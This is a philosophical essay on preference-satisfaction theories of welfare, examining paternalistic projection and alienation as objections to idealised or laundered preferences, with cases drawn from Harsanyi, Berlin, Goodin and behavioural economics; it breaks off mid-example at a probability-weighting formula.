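# Paternalistic projection and alienation: two objections to laundered or idealised preferences

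## Actual, informed and idealised preferences

According to preference-satisfaction theories of welfare, a person's life goes better for her to the extent that she gets what she prefers. The two main rivals are hedonism, on which welfare consists in pleasurable experience, and objective-list theories, on which certain things, such as friendship or understanding, are good for people whether or not they want them. Welfare economics relies on preference theories. In cost-benefit analysis, economists infer people's preferences from what they are willing to pay, and measure how well off people are by how far those preferences are satisfied. Much of the theories' appeal is that an official who follows them can defer to each person's own preferences instead of deciding what is good for her.

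Most defenders of the approach nevertheless correct people's preferences before counting them. Because people prefer some things out of ignorance, confusion or haste, theorists and policy-makers replace their actual preferences with those they would have if they were better informed, more consistent or free of bias. This substitution faces two objections. The first, paternalistic projection, is that the person doing the correcting may attribute to someone, as her own corrected preference, whatever he thinks she ought to prefer. The second, alienation, is that even if he identifies her corrected preference accurately, she may not recognise, care about or endorse it. Both objections appear under several names in moral philosophy, political philosophy and welfare economics.

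### Why theories move beyond actual preferences

The simplest version of the view says that one state of affairs is better for a person than another just in case she actually prefers it, all things considered. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) calls this the unrestricted actual-preference theory and lists three standard objections to it. Some preferences have little to do with the person's own welfare, like the preference that leads someone to give to charity. Some people's preferences may run in a circle, which facts about being better off cannot do. And some preferences rest on false beliefs. For example, Ahmed wants to catch the 7pm train and believes he must leave the house at 6pm, when in fact 6.30 would do. He likes being at home and would stay the extra half hour if he knew this, but he actually prefers leaving at 6, so the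 theory implies that leaving at 6 is better for him.

The usual repair is to count only self-regarding preferences, and to replace a person's actual preferences with something like those she would have if she were rational and fully informed. Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, instead defends a theory built on actual desires alone, on which satisfying an ill-informed desire can leave a person worse off overall because it frustrates weightier desires he also has. Ahmed gets his 6pm departure but loses half an hour at home, which he wanted more. This reply works well for Ahmed because his mistaken desire conflicts with something he already wants more. It works less well where ignorance has shaped nearly everything a person wants, since she may have no weightier actual desire that is frustrated. Most philosophers and welfare economists idealise preferences instead.

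In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi explained why he would not drop preferences and simply say what is good for people. His principle of "preference autonomy" holds that the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for an individual can only be that individual's own wants and preferences. Harsanyi could make sense of the claim that someone irrationally wants a thing that is bad for him only if it meant that the person's own preferences, at some deeper level, conflict with what he is now trying to get. He therefore separated "manifest" preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on error, sloppy reasoning or passing emotion, from "true" preferences, which the person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Idealising preferences in this way is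 meant to let us criticise what people want while still deferring to them, and projection and alienation are both ways in which it can fail.

### Three kinds of preference

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes three kinds of preference satisfaction theory. Actual-preference theories base welfare on the preferences people happen to have in the setting where they choose. Informed-preference theories base it on the preferences people can form from accurate information and considered judgement about their options and circumstances. Ideal-preference theories base it on the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Informed and ideal preferences must both meet an information condition and a consistency condition, but to different degrees. Ideal preferences must rest on complete information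 and be fully consistent with one another, while informed preferences need not.

Ahmed's actual preference is to leave at 6. If he knew the journey time, he would prefer to leave at 6.30, which is his informed preference. Suppose the train is also running twenty minutes late, which nobody at his house could know. With complete information he would prefer to leave at 6.50, which is his ideal preference. All three are in some sense Ahmed's preferences, and which one determines what is good for him depends on how much knowledge the theory assumes he has. Fumagalli defends the informed version and considers the ideal version untenable. He also allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice, which is sensible, though it means that somebody has to decide how much is required. "Idealised preference" is a convenient name for both informed and ideal preferences, since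 each is a preference the person would have under specified better conditions.

### Four kinds of correction

Correcting a preference with true information is the least controversial way to idealise it. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it the best treatment. Medicine A would cure him and B would do almost nothing. Ron's actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A. The correction changes only his belief about which medicine will work, and his aim is still to get well. Even here, Harsanyi points out, the informed preference is a theoretical construct. We can observe Ron asking for B, but unless someone tells him the facts, we have to infer his preference for A.

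Logical consistency is a different requirement. Suppose a diner prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. Her preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. They also expose her to a sure loss. Starting with pie, she will pay a little to swap it for ice cream, a little more to swap that for cake, and a little more again to get back to pie. To be consistent, she has to change at least one preference, but transitivity does not determine which. If she reverses her preference for cake over ice cream, ice cream becomes her favourite. Reversing ice cream over pie makes pie her favourite, and reversing pie over cake makes cake her favourite.

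A related problem leads economists to correct preferences in practice. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* (Hédoin 2015) explains that if a person picks *x* when only *x* and *y* are on offer, but picks *y* when a third option is added, the economist cannot tell from her choices which of the two is better for her. One response is to look past the choices to "laundered" preferences, which the economist presumes to be stable. Fumagalli is fairly optimistic about this. He cites experiments in which people were willing to revise their choices when they saw that they were intransitive. That is good evidence that people care about consistency, but the person, or whoever revises on her behalf, still has to decide which way to revise.

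Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding correction in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A smoker may know the mortality figures without really attending to them, so Brandt wanted a test that would make people attend to the facts. He called it "cognitive psychotherapy", though the term has little to do with any school of clinical practice. The person repeatedly brings to mind information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt excluded every other influence that real therapists use, including the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, reward, punishment and artificially induced relaxation, because each could introduce someone else's values. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive or arise from this process, and irrational if it would not survive.

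A man may eat compulsively while fully aware of the danger to his health. In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, he would repeatedly bring that danger vividly to mind, and his craving would count as irrational if it faded and rational if it persisted. Brandt openly accepted that some desires people learn very firmly at an early age may resist extinction by any means and so count as rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake, since the desires of compulsive eaters and alcoholics look like paradigm cases of irrationality.

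Harsanyi avoided the result by requiring informed preferences to be genuine, and he classed compulsive behaviour, such as excessive hand-washing, as the product of "spurious" preferences. His verdict on the compulsive is easier to accept than Brandt's, but it depends on someone's ability to tell genuine preferences from spurious ones, the sort of judgement Brandt had tried to keep out. Brandt did not keep values out altogether either. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* finds that his procedure assumes self-scrutiny and analysis are worth more than spontaneous self-expression, though it treats this degree of value-ladenness as unobjectionable.

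Moral filtering removes preferences rather than improving them. Harsanyi wanted to exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", and he said plainly that these may be a person's true preferences under Harsanyi's own definition. A sadist can be well informed and perfectly consistent. Harsanyi based the exclusion on the view that our obligations to one another come from general goodwill and human sympathy. No amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. The sadist therefore remains a member of the moral community, but we exclude the hostile part of his personality when we add up social utility.

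Unlike the other corrections, this filter concerns what society should count, and it leaves open whether cruelty would be good for the sadist himself. Several philosophers object to using it in a theory of welfare because they think what is good for a person is a separate question from what is morally good. "Laundering" covers moral filtering as well as factual and logical correction, and the political theorist Robert Goodin has defended the practice under that name.

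### What the idealised person wants, and what her wants settle

An idealised person can have preferences about her own idealised life or about the life of her actual self. An idealised Ahmed who knows every train time in the country would not want a timetable for himself, but a timetable would be near the top of what he wants for the actual Ahmed, who is about to leave half an hour early. Theories based on what the idealised person wants for herself therefore risk giving the actual person goods suited to a situation she is not in. For that reason many theorists, including Peter Railton with his fully informed advisor, ask what the idealised person would want for her actual self. In the version that Loeb (1995) quotes, Railton identifies a person's good with what he would want himself to want or pursue if he contemplated his present situation from a fully and vividly informed standpoint. Fumagalli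 builds the same focus on the actual self into both informed and ideal theories.

The link between preference and welfare can also be read in two ways. On the constitutive reading, being well off consists in satisfying the right preferences, so medicine A is good for Ron because an informed Ron would want it for himself. On the evidential reading, the preference is evidence of what is good for him, as a thermometer reading is evidence of fever. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the constitutive claim and keep the evidential one. They argue that welfare economics needs no philosophical theory of well-being, because when people pursue their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them.

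Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, gives three conditions for treating people's preferences as evidence of their well-being. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and choose with their own well-being in view. Someone who drinks from a glass without knowing that it contains arsenic fails the first condition. Someone who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger is not choosing for her own sake, so her choice is weak evidence of her welfare.

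An economist must already have some notion of what is good for people to apply these conditions, as Hausman concedes. He relies on platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off. Hersch objects that such platitudes support life-satisfaction surveys or life-expectancy figures just as well, and so give no reason to favour preferences when the measures disagree. Hausman's concession matters more here than Hersch's objection, because it means that whoever decides which preferences are trustworthy evidence of a person's good relies on a view of what that good is.

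### Lena and the adviser

An invented case illustrates both objections. Lena is a musician who plays in whatever ensembles will hire her, teaches a few pupils and earns very little. A careers adviser looks at her circumstances and tells her that if she were fully informed, she would prefer to be an accountant.

The adviser has to imagine the informed Lena because nobody can observe her, even though his claim sounds as much like a factual report as the claim that Ron would prefer medicine A. He chooses which facts she considers, starting with pensions, sick pay and what musicians earn at fifty, and how vividly she pictures them. He also has to judge how she would weigh them against an evening when the playing goes well, which no fact about salaries can tell him. If he uses the weight he would give security himself, or the weight he thinks any sensible person should give it, the preference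 for accountancy is his own. This is projection, and he may be entirely sincere in doing it.

One way to detect paternalistic projection is to ask what would make the adviser withdraw his claim that an informed Lena would choose accountancy. Suppose Lena goes through all the figures carefully, more than once, and still prefers music. The adviser might concede that he was wrong about her. If he replies that she cannot have taken the figures in properly, because anyone who had would choose accountancy, then no fact about Lena could count against his claim. Sennett makes the same complaint about insisting that an alcoholic who keeps drinking has not fully appreciated the facts, since at worst this begs the question. Greaves and Lederman guard against a related error by barring "substantive" conditions of rationality, which we could justify only by a prior claim about what is better for the person,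 such as that a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless. A theorist who includes such a condition has an objective-list theory and is presenting its results as preferences.

Suppose instead that the adviser has been scrupulous and is right that Lena, if she vividly grasped every relevant fact, would want her actual self to retrain. Lena follows his reasoning and believes the conclusion, but accountancy still doesn't appeal to her, because nothing she cares about connects her to the life her informed self recommends. When Ahmed learns the journey time, his preference changes at once, and he can explain the change because his new preference serves wants he already had, whereas Lena can't explain in this way why she should want to retrain.

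Greaves and Lederman note that some theorists require idealised preferences to agree with the person's actual fundamental values, while others let those values change. If informed Lena still cares about music above all and recommends accountancy as a way to pay for it, actual Lena has a reason she can recognise. If the facts have changed what informed Lena fundamentally cares about, actual Lena may have no such reason. On the constitutive reading, accountancy is still better for her, a conclusion critics find hard to accept. On the evidential reading, her indifference might count as evidence that it is not.

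Lena might also have this experience with a preference she has actually held. At a weekend workshop with the adviser, surrounded by charts and people making sensible plans, she could come to prefer accountancy and say so, then find on Tuesday that she no longer recognises the preference as hers.

Projection and alienation can occur separately. The scrupulous adviser projects nothing, but Lena is still alienated. The careless adviser may invent her informed preference because he himself values pensions, then describe it so persuasively that she adopts it, retrains and never regrets it. Her considered acceptance of it, or reflective endorsement, would then be real, even though his original claim about what she would prefer was based only on his own opinion.

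## Paternalistic projection: attributing the preferences people ought to have

Lena's careless adviser presented his own opinion as her informed preference. A launderer is whoever decides which preferences to correct and how. He commits paternalistic projection when he claims that someone would prefer something under better conditions, his own view of what she ought to prefer determines that claim, and he gives the claim the authority her own preference would have. For example, he might count satisfying this supposed preference as part of her welfare, or use it to override what she actually wants.

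A projected claim can still be true. An adviser who consults only his own values may happen to describe what the informed person would want, just as a doctor who prescribes the same drug to everyone will sometimes prescribe the right one. The objection concerns how the launderer reached his claim, so it does not show that the claim is false.

### Four things that resemble projection

Tomas is seventy-eight and lives alone in a farmhouse at the end of a steep lane. His social worker, Ines, thinks he should move to a residential home. If she takes his car keys on an icy morning, she coerces him without having to claim anything about what he would want if he knew more. If she instead writes in his file that a fully informed Tomas would prefer the home, she may be projecting without forcing him to do anything.

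Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that the wrong in paternalism is substituting one's own judgement for another person's about which ends to pursue or how to pursue them. On this view, paternalism does not require force, though people often equate the two. Bribing someone or withholding information can be paternalistic, but rational persuasion is not. Cholbi adds that paternalists need not realise that they think their own judgement superior. Projection is a substitution of this kind, in which the launderer also presents his judgement as the other person's.

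An honest mistake is different again. A neighbour might tell Ines that Tomas hates cooking, and Ines might pass this on to the council. When Tomas says that he cooks every day, she corrects the file. She was wrong, but she relied on evidence about Tomas and gave up the claim when she got better evidence.

Ines might also tell Tomas openly that the home would be better for him, even if no amount of information would make him want it. He may find this insulting, but he knows it is her opinion and can argue that independence matters more than safety. If she says instead that he himself would prefer the home, he has to argue about an imaginary version of himself whose views she has already decided.

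Moral filtering doesn't require a claim about what an idealised Tomas would want. If Tomas, out of spite, wants the council to refuse his neighbour a grant, the council can ignore that preference for the neighbour's sake, much as Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences. The council would be projecting only if it also claimed that Tomas really wishes his neighbour well.

### Internal and external paternalism

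A paternalist who thinks someone's judgement is mistaken needs a standard to judge it by. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, classifies paternalism by the source of that standard. In one example, a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood, and a physician gives it anyway because their society regards religious beliefs as mistaken. In another, Mr R. breaks his neck in a riding competition and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse his request on the grounds that Mr R. is not thinking in terms of the values he has long lived by.

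The physician's standard is external to Mr R.'s point of view, while the intern's is internal because it consists of judgements that Mr R. would make under suitable conditions. These could be the judgements of his "true self", the stable core of what he values, or of his "ideal self", his present self with a fuller imagination or more coherent judgements. Ben-Moshe also distinguishes cases by whether the person could come to recognise the standard's authority by deliberating. Paternalism is easiest to justify when the standard is internal and the person could come to recognise its authority, since the paternalist is then protecting what that person values.

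In a note, Ben-Moshe explains that an external paternalist replaces the person's judgements with her own or other people's, while an internal paternalist replaces them with those the person would make under suitable conditions. Projection is external paternalism presented as internal. The launderer applies his own standard, calls it the person's, and so claims a justification he does not have. An onlooker may be unable to tell projection from internal paternalism. The intern could refuse Mr R.'s request in the same words whether she had listened carefully to his wife or simply thought that nobody should choose to die.

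Ben-Moshe therefore says that physicians who act as internal paternalists should know the patient well or consult people who do, deliberate with the patient at length, and be wary of imposing their own values.

### Where the launderer's values get in

A launderer must first choose the ideal conditions. Full imaginative acquaintance and coherence are both familiar ideals in philosophy, but they can support different conclusions. Imagining life on a ventilator more vividly might strengthen Mr R.'s wish to die, while making his judgements more coherent might weaken it. The choice between his true self and his ideal self also matters. The evidence about his true self is mostly what he told his wife in the past, while the evidence about his ideal self is mostly what he may come to think. An intern who already wants him to live can pick whichever standard supports that outcome.

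The conditions the launderer fixes may not determine what a person would prefer. Mr R. might insist that he wants to die as soon as possible and also that what he values most is seeing his son marry next year. Coherence requires him to give something up, but it does not determine what. He might settle the matter in a particular way on reflection, which would give the intern a fact to discover, but if nothing about him settles it, any answer she supplies comes from her. She will find it hard to tell these cases apart, because in both she has run out of evidence.

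The launderer's values can also affect how he treats an answer he dislikes. If Mr R. talks his situation through over a long period and still prefers to die, the intern could accept that she misjudged him, or she could say that the trauma is still distorting his thinking. Ben-Moshe holds that insisting on a patient's true self eventually becomes a mistake or "mere bluff", and that the physicians should then concede. But when they should concede depends on the patient's psychology and the situation, so a determined launderer has room to delay.

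An intern can reject her patient's answer without projecting if she has separate evidence, such as a high fever, that he is reasoning badly. She projects if her only evidence is the answer itself. She can also project without rejecting any answer outright, by accepting answers she likes at once and asking him to reconsider those she dislikes. Each request may be reasonable on its own, but if she stops asking only when he agrees with her, he can never give a final answer that she dislikes.

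### Berlin on the "real self"

The best-known statement of the danger is a political one, in Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. The lecture contrasts negative liberty, freedom from interference by others, with positive liberty, which begins from the wish to be one's own master. Talk of self-mastery suggests that a person has one self that commands and another that obeys. Berlin described how thinkers came to identify the commanding self with reason and call it the "real" self, and how some then identified it with something larger than the individual, such as a state or a church. Anyone who claims to speak for people's real selves can then bully or even torture actual people, confident that he is giving them what they truly want.

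Berlin accepted that we may sometimes justifiably coerce people for the sake of goals they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objected to equating what a person would choose "if he were something he is not" with what that person actually seeks and chooses, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". A launderer who equates the two can deny that he is coercing anyone, on the grounds that he is only giving people what they have already willed.

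Ines may be right that Tomas would choose the home if he knew how long an ambulance takes to reach the farm, but it does not follow that he has chosen it, or that moving him there against his protests respects his will. Preference theorists need not make this inference. Harsanyi used Ron's informed preference to say which medicine was good for Ron, and never suggested that Ron had asked for it. Berlin's argument therefore rules out treating an idealised preference as consent, but it does not refute idealised-preference theories of welfare. Harsanyi's habit of calling such preferences "true" makes it easier to mistake them for consent.

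The impersonation, treating an idealised preference as the person's actual one, would be a mistake even if the launderer had identified that preference correctly. Projection makes it dangerous, because rulers who may both decide what their subjects' hidden wishes are and act on them cannot be contradicted by anything the subjects say. Berlin's evidence that this happens is historical. He conceded that a manipulator could do the same with negative liberty, by redefining the self that others must leave alone, but claimed that positive liberty had lent itself to this more easily.

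### Goodin's case for laundering

Leaving everyone's preferences uncorrected also causes problems. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that we cannot use amounts of utility alone to distinguish what a starving person gains by eating better from what he gains by indulging his sadism. The usual response is to appeal to rights, which protect people from others' meddlesome or sadistic preferences. Goodin thinks this gives up on utility too soon. He argues that if some preferences are "dirty", we should try to launder them before discarding them altogether.

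The economist Bierbrauer introduces the proposal through Amartya Sen's puzzle about people's preferences over each other's private choices, such as which books to read. Welfare economics, if applied rigidly, implies that one person should censor another's reading and compensate him for it if both would be better off. Laundering the censor's meddlesome preference would remove the case for this bargain.

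Economists usually treat preferences as a ranking of social states and do not discuss what underlies it. Goodin's defence depends on his claim that there is much more to individual utilities than numbers and rankings. He argues that we hesitate to launder preferences only because we are unsure what they are made of. Examining what underlies the ranking also gives a reason to think that people would censor some of their preferences themselves. For example, a man may enjoy malicious gossip and wish that he didn't. A policy that ignores the malicious preference favours one of his own preferences over another.

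The appeal to self-censorship is a good answer to anyone who thinks that correcting a preference always means overruling the person who has it, but it works only where there is evidence that this particular person wants to be rid of the preference. Some sadists don't want to be rid of their sadism. An official who tells such a man that he would censor the preference himself is attributing to him the conscience she thinks he should have. Her moral filter required no claim about his deeper wishes, and by adding one she has turned it into projection. She would do better to say that society will not help him hurt people, whatever he wants.

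Defenders of laundering can also argue that judging other people's interests is unavoidable. If a keen walker asks the council to keep a footpath open because it is in his interests, and not merely because he wants it, he expects the councillors to understand his reason. If they can understand it, they could have worked it out before he spoke. This is right, so judging someone's interests from outside is not in itself projection. The councillors project only if the reasons they find would motivate them but not him.

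### Does specifying the conditions make the preference yours?

The worry about projection can be turned into a general argument against idealising preferences:

1. Nobody can observe what a person would prefer under better conditions, so someone has to specify the conditions and infer her preference.
2. Specifying the conditions requires value judgements.
3. Those value judgements are the specifier's and not the person's.
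4. If the specifier's value judgements help to determine which preference he attributes to her, the result is his own preference.
5. So every idealised preference is the specifier's own preference, and counting it as hers is paternalistic projection.

Premise 1 is true of most people a policy affects, but a launderer who can give people the facts and ask them again has much less to infer.

The value judgements in premise 2 vary greatly in size. Ahmed himself wants to know how long his journey to the station takes, so including that fact requires almost no value judgement. Deciding how long a smoker should dwell on lung disease requires more, and ruling out a life spent counting blades of grass requires far more.

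Premise 3 is often true, but people sometimes specify the conditions for themselves. Someone might ask a friend to ignore anything she says after midnight, or resolve to make no big decisions in the first month after a death. An adviser can also ask his client which facts she would want to consider and in what frame of mind, so that she sets the standard, even though he may still misjudge her answer.

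The argument fails at premise 4. An examiner's choice of questions affects the marks, but the answers still belong to the candidates. Let *P(s, C)* be the preference that person *s* would have under conditions *C*. The specifier chooses *C*, but the result still depends on *s* as long as different people would have different preferences under the same conditions. If *C* is knowing the journey time, Ahmed would want to leave at 6.30, while a man who hates to hurry would still want to leave at 6. The specifier may have no preference about when either of them leaves.

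In some cases, however, the result can be the specifier's own. He may build so much into *C* that *P(s, C)* is the same for everyone, for instance by requiring them to "appreciate the importance of financial security". Or he may choose between several defensible versions of *C* by looking at the different answers they give for the same person. Perhaps Tomas would prefer the home after a trial week there in January, but the farmhouse after one in June. Either week would give him relevant experience. If Ines picks January because she knows which preference it will produce, the preference comes from Tomas, but she has selected it.

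So only a narrower conclusion than premise 5 follows. An idealised preference is the person's own to the extent that it depends on her and stays the same across reasonable choices of conditions. Where it varies with that choice, the launderer should not report a single answer as what she would prefer. Ron would prefer medicine A under any sensible conditions. Preferences about careers, homes and the end of life are much less likely to be this stable, and advisers also tend to have strong views on these matters.

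### An experiment on choosing for others

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) tested whether people who restrict others' choices draw on their own mistakes or their own ideals. At a Cologne laboratory in summer 2018, 303 "Choice Architects" decided which options later participants, the "Choosers", could have. Each menu had three options, each pairing a payment on the day of the experiment with one six months later. One menu offered nothing now and €15 later, €2 now and €12 later, or €4 now and €2 later. The Architects could remove any option as long as they left at least one.

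The design ruled out several innocent reasons for removing an option. Architects could send the Chooser a message or flag an option as inadvisable, so they did not have to remove it to express an opinion. Their pay did not depend on their decisions about Choosers. Choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one could not spare them temptation.

Architects removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%. About 38% of them never removed anything in the main condition. When they restricted the choice, they described the smaller set as better for the Chooser 65% of the time and as worse about a quarter of the time. They seem to have disapproved of impatience itself, and not only of present bias, the excessive pull of immediate rewards, which economists often cite to defend such restrictions. Architects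 restricted choices no less when the experimenters delayed every payment by a week, so that no reward was immediate.

Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish two ways of reasoning from oneself to others. In mistakes-projective paternalism, an Architect who takes the quick money and wishes she didn't may assume that others share her weakness, and protect them from it. In ideals-projective paternalism, she acts as if others share, or ought to share, her own ideals. In the model, a person's mistake is *m = u − c*, where *u* is her ideal choice, *c* is her actual choice and higher numbers mean more patience. People who choose patiently for themselves probably have more patient ideals and make smaller mistakes. Patient Architects should therefore impose less patience on others than impatient ones do if Architects mainly project mistakes, and more if they mainly project ideals. A planner with accurate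 information about Choosers would show neither pattern.

The experimenters measured the Architects' own patience by having them choose between payments for themselves online, three to six days before the laboratory session. More patient Architects imposed more patience on Choosers. Among the 179 Architects in this analysis who had removed options, the most patient set the largest early payment they allowed €1.04 lower than the least patient did. When Architects had to pick a single option for the Chooser, the gap was €1.59, and it was about as large (€1.66) when the analysis included those who never removed anything. The Architects who left Choosers free apparently had the same tendency to judge others' good by their own ideals, but declined to act on it.

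Not all of this is paternalistic projection, because ideals projection also covers Architects who believe that Choosers share their ideals. An Architect who wrongly believes this has made an honest mistake, and such mistakes were common. The least patient Architects expected an unrestricted Chooser to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient Architects did. With these expectations held fixed, the €1.04 gap in imposed limits fell to €0.54 and was only marginally significant. The relationship disappeared in a further check for measurement error. False beliefs about what Choosers would pick may therefore explain much of the effect.

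Other results are harder to explain as honest mistakes. Telling Architects how unrestricted participants had chosen reduced neither their false beliefs nor their ideals projection, though this information should have corrected an ordinary factual error. In another condition, the experimenters replaced the early and late payments with two currencies, paid at the same time, whose exchange rate only the Chooser knew. Architects then had no basis for disapproving of what the Chooser wanted. They restricted the choice and called the restriction helpful in 11.7% of rounds, compared with 26.0% in the main condition.

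The Architects did take the Choosers into account, though. They set a limit €0.31 lower for someone who called himself impatient and often regretted his decisions than for someone who was impatient and happy about it. Their own ideals seem to have mattered most when they knew little about the Chooser, and most officials who correct preferences on behalf of a population are in the same position.

A similar pattern appeared in views about policy. Among 403 participants in Germany, those who smoked were less likely to favour higher tobacco taxes in Switzerland, and those who binge drank more often were less likely to favour higher alcohol taxes there. A follow-up survey in the United States, which controlled for beliefs about whether the policies work, found significant evidence of ideals projection for two of the four policies.

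The evidence about idealised preferences is indirect. Nobody asked the Architects what a better-informed Chooser would prefer, so the experiment does not show that they would have attributed their own ideals to that Chooser. The sums were also small, and the impatient options were poor bargains, since a Chooser who took €4 now and €2 later gave up €9. Ambuehl and colleagues hope to study "professional paternalists" such as doctors and policy-makers. Their training might weaken the effect or make them more confident of their own ideals.

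### Practical tests for projection

The two tests below are a proposal that follows from the definition of projection, not an established method. First, before he starts, the launderer should be able to describe an answer that he would dislike but that his procedure could return. Second, if he has advised two hundred people and every one of them turned out to want what he wanted for them, he should be able to explain why. There may be a good explanation. For example, nearly all informed patients with pneumonia want the effective drug because nearly all of them want to recover, and their doctor can confirm this by asking them.

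The launderer should also write down both the conditions and the point at which he will stop asking before he learns what answers they produce. He should apply them to preferences he approves of as well as those he doesn't. If Ines wants Tomas to reconsider the farmhouse after a hard winter, she should be equally willing to ask the residents of the home to reconsider after a dull winter.

Several people who disagree about how much safety matters could also read Tomas's file and independently say what he would prefer if he were informed. If their answers match their own values, the file does not settle the question, and Ines's answer alone deserves little weight. If they agree, their agreement is weaker evidence when they all trained in the same profession.

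Lastly, the launderer can drop the words "she would prefer" and say openly that the outcome is good for her. If his case is just as strong, the attributed preference contributed nothing, and he should defend the claim about her good instead. If his case is weaker, he should be able to point to what he has lost, such as something she said, did or regretted that showed what she wants and not merely what he would want in her place.

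## Correcting mistakes in choice: the dispute over preference purification

A launderer might hope to avoid projection by correcting only mistakes in reasoning. The rules of consistent choice seem to apply whatever a person wants, so the launderer would not need an opinion about what she ought to want. Many behavioural economists, who study how people's choices depart from standard rational choice theory, have tried something like this. When someone's choices are inconsistent, these economists try to reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on if she had reasoned without error, and use those preferences to measure her welfare. Hausman calls this preference purification.

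Preference purification works well for some mistakes. In some retail energy markets, suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often miss the cheapest because the tariffs are so complicated. These customers would clearly rather pay less. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept corrections of this sort because the tariffs can be ranked by price, regardless of what customers think of them. They deny that economists can correct choices in the same way in the cases that made behavioural economics famous.

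In one of these, an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we cannot determine from the theory of rational choice whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Read and van Leeuwen found something similar with office snacks. Workers who picked a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Today's hunger is irrelevant to next week's snack, but it does not follow that a healthy snack, such as an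 apple, is the correct choice.

### The perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for correcting such choices in *Nudge* (2008). Their central example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so she may as well choose the arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". Thaler and Sunstein treat a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The director therefore needs to know what her customers would choose under those conditions. Knowing this helps her only if that choice does not also depend on the display.

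Infante and colleagues test the assumption with a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary customer, takes the cream cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer, the self-control of Gandhi and all published information. They ask whether he would choose the same food regardless of which was at the front.

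SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts settled which was better for him, he would work it out and have the willpower to act on it. But nobody has shown that there is a formula for weighing health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues ask us to suppose that his premises don't determine the answer. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever catches his eye, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he follows it. His choices can therefore depend on the display even though he makes no mistakes.

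Someone might reply that a fully rational person must have a preference between any two options. SuperReasoner would then have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily. The director could not know which preference he would make up, and it would be very strange to say that Joe had it all along. So even on this stricter view of rationality, the director has no hidden preference of Joe's to discover.

According to Infante and colleagues, economists who assume that Joe does have such a preference picture him as an "inner rational agent" inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent reasons perfectly, but the shell gives it poor information and fails to carry out its decisions. Purifying Joe's preferences would mean looking past the shell to find what the inner agent wants. The problem is that these economists offer psychological explanations of people's errors but not of the rational choices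 from which those errors supposedly depart.

Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. System 2 looks like a candidate for the inner agent, but Infante and colleagues doubt that it can play that role. System 2 evolved later than System 1 and seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty, so we have no particular reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

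The cafeteria argument is convincing against anyone who infers a mistake merely because a choice depends on its context. It does not show that such choices can never be corrected, because the example is set up so that nothing about Joe determines which choice is right. Another customer might have firm views about cake that do determine it.

### A numerical correction: error or caution?

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed a way to purify preferences with a formula. A doctor, for example, might have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical gambles with her health. Her answers conflict with expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard that theory as the right standard for decisions under risk, but they describe how people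 actually choose with cumulative prospect theory, in which people act as if they replaced each probability *p* with a decision weight *w(p)* and gave extra weight to losses. They fit this model to the patient's answers, keep the utilities it yields, and remove the probability weighting and loss aversion as biases.

The following example uses invented figures to illustrate their method and leaves out loss aversion. Full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. The patient says she is indifferent between living with her condition for certain and a treatment with a 50% chance of full health and a 50% chance of death. Taken at face value, her answer means that life with the condition has a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50.

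Now suppose that the doctor corrects her answer with a standard weighting function:

*w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)*, with *g* = 0.61.

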